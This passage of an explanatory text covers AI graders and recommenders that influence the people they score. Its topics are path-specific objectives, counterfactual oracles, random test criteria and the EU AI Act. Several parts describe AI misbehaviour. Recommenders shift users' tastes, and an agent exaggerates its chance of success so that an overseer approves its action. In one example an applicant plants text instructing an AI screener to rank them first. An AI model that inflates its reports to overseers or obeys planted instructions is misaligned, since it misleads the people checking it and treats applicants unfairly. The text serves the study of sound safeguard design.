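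Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person and take the short way. A path-specific objective instead scores each plan as if the person stayed put whatever the robot did. Pushing then achieves nothing and the short way is still blocked, so the robot goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short way, because its calculation starts from where the person is now. In general, the system chooses the action with the highest

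expected reward if it takes that action while the protected part of the world develops as it would have under a default action

For a recommender, the protected part could be users' tastes. Training would count the clicks users would have made if their tastes had developed under, say, random recommendations. It would ignore any extra clicks that come from a change in tastes, whereas the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tried punishes the recommender for the change itself.

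Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in the simulated news recommender where context swapping had failed. Users' tastes still drifted, but more slowly, and accuracy barely fell. In this simulation, tastes drift even when the recommender chooses articles at random.

Removing the incentive therefore didn't prevent influence, as Carroll and colleagues also found with myopic training. The method is safe only if the system does little harm when it has no incentive to change anyone. That may be true for a voter who hears arguments from many sides. It would be false if the articles people find most interesting also radicalised them, because a recommender could then radicalise its users just by recommending what interests them.

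Designers also have to decide which parts of a person to protect, then estimate how those parts would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions, and simulations can establish it only for simulated people.

### Forecasts scored only when nobody sees them

Self-fulfilling forecasts need a different remedy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Every so often, at random, the designers hide the answer, wait for the outcome and score the forecast automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the system gets nothing. Its reward is

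R = I × S

where S is the score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A forecast that people read can't earn anything, so the system has no reason to choose one that would influence them.

Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If investors see a forecast, the profit will instead be 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecaster that kept retraining on published results would drift up to 10.5, the only forecast that comes true after investors read it. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because publishing a forecast still changed the profit.

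The answers therefore describe what would happen without the forecast. This suits warnings, such as which pupils will drop out if nobody helps them, because the school hopes to prevent what the warning predicts. The answers are less useful to an investor who wants to know what the profit will be. A driving test office could use them to learn how North driving school's candidates would do without a published forecast, which it couldn't learn from its ordinary records.

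The method works only for questions that somebody can settle while the answer stays hidden. A hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will work must try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle at those times, because the first would then be forecasting a world that the second had influenced. Learning is also slow, because if the designers hide one answer in 100, the system learns from only that one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model of the world that the system plans with. Its users can read every answer, but the forecast is only as good as that model.

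### Hidden and random criteria

The remaining remedies reduce what people gain by gaming the score. If people don't know which part of their conduct will count, they have more reason to attend to all of it.

Suppose a driving test has a parking section and a junctions section. An hour of practice adds 3 points in parking or 2 at junctions, and a candidate needs 40 points in total. The quickest way to pass is to practise parking for 14 hours and skip junctions. Suppose the office then announces that it will toss a coin on the day and test only one section, with a pass mark of 20. A candidate can be sure of passing with 7 hours of parking and 10 of junctions, while 7 hours of parking alone gives a 50% chance. Practising both is the better choice if a pass is worth more than 20 hours of effort to the candidate. If it is worth less, practising only parking is better than practising both.

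Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse a similar problem in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. A worker has two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. A risk-averse worker who is unsure how much each task will count towards pay divides their effort more evenly. But they also bear more risk for the same total effort, and the employer has to compensate them for it. Uncertainty is more likely to be worth this cost when the employer needs both tasks done together and the worker has only a weak preference between them. A worker who didn't mind risk would still put all their effort into the task with the better average return.

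Choosing criteria at random doesn't stop a trick that works on all of them. For example, an applicant could plant text in an application instructing an AI screener to rank them first, and this would work whether the screener was checking experience or education. Using several measures at once, or grading features that cause the outcome, can increase the reward for real improvement relative to tricks, but only if the grader has the causal knowledge discussed earlier.

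A grader can sometimes leave the incentive to exaggerate in place and allow for it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) describes an AI agent that reports how likely its planned action is to succeed. The agent gets a higher reward for an accurate report, but it also gains if a high report gets the action approved. Suppose exaggerating lowers its reward by the square of the exaggeration, approval adds 0.04, and the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success. Exaggerating by 20 points lowers the reward by 0.2² = 0.04, the same amount that approval adds. If the overseer approves only reports of 90% or more, agents with a true chance of 70% or more will report enough to get through, and the others would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval.

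The overseer then makes the right decision every time, although a report of 90% could come from an agent whose true chance is anywhere from 70% to 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent. In this example the limit is 0.3² = 0.09. If approval is worth more than that, an agent with slightly less than a 70% chance would gain by reporting 100%, and no bar could prevent its approval. The overseer also has to know how much the agent values approval, which is hard to measure in a trained AI system.

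### Secrecy and the right to know the rules

People have a strong claim to know the rules that decide their marks, jobs or benefits. They can't deliberately follow a standard they have never seen, and they can't easily challenge a mistake in applying it. When the rules are secret, people also act on guesses about them, as the job applicants facing an AI did. Well-connected people tend to learn a secret rule first, so hiding it can make gaming less common but more unfair.

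The case for secrecy is strongest for details that nobody needs to know to comply. In Gujarat, everybody knew that the colleges would recheck 20% of readings, but not which ones. A driving test office can likewise keep the test route and the date of any retest secret but publish everything else, so that candidates can still contest their results.

This compromise fails if the criteria are easy to fake, as many of the phone habits in the Kenyan experiment were. The need for secrecy is then a sign that people can meet the criterion without doing what the rule is for. A bank trying to catch fraudsters may have to accept that, but a grader deciding who gets a loan or a job should usually switch to a criterion that is harder to fake, even if it predicts slightly less well than the old one does while secret.

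### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include marking exams, selecting job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits.

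The wording fits the earlier example of a bank whose high interest rates help cause the defaults it predicts, but it fits several other mechanisms poorly. A system can make everyone equally easy to predict without being biased in the usual sense. If a company releases fixed versions of a model, compares their results and keeps the best one, it may not have a system that "continues to learn", even though this kind of selection can favour versions that change people. Ordinary recommenders of videos and articles are not on the high-risk list.

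Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some social scoring, which means using AI to evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, a city may not use AI to refuse people housing because of their parking fines, but a proportionate score used for its original purpose remains legal. The article restricts how people are treated because of a score, but doesn't cover what they do to raise it or whether the grader has lowered the standard.

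Article 5 also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban could cover extreme steering. It would be much harder to apply to a recommender that gradually shifts its users' tastes, because somebody would have to prove both the technique and the harm.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This helps people contest a result, but it doesn't require the grader to publish its formula beforehand.

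The bans on social scoring and manipulation have applied since February 2, 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses listed above. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and exams, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't oblige the developer of an exam-marking or hiring system to do anything about feedback loops. A testing office that lowers its own cut-off without using AI falls outside the Act.
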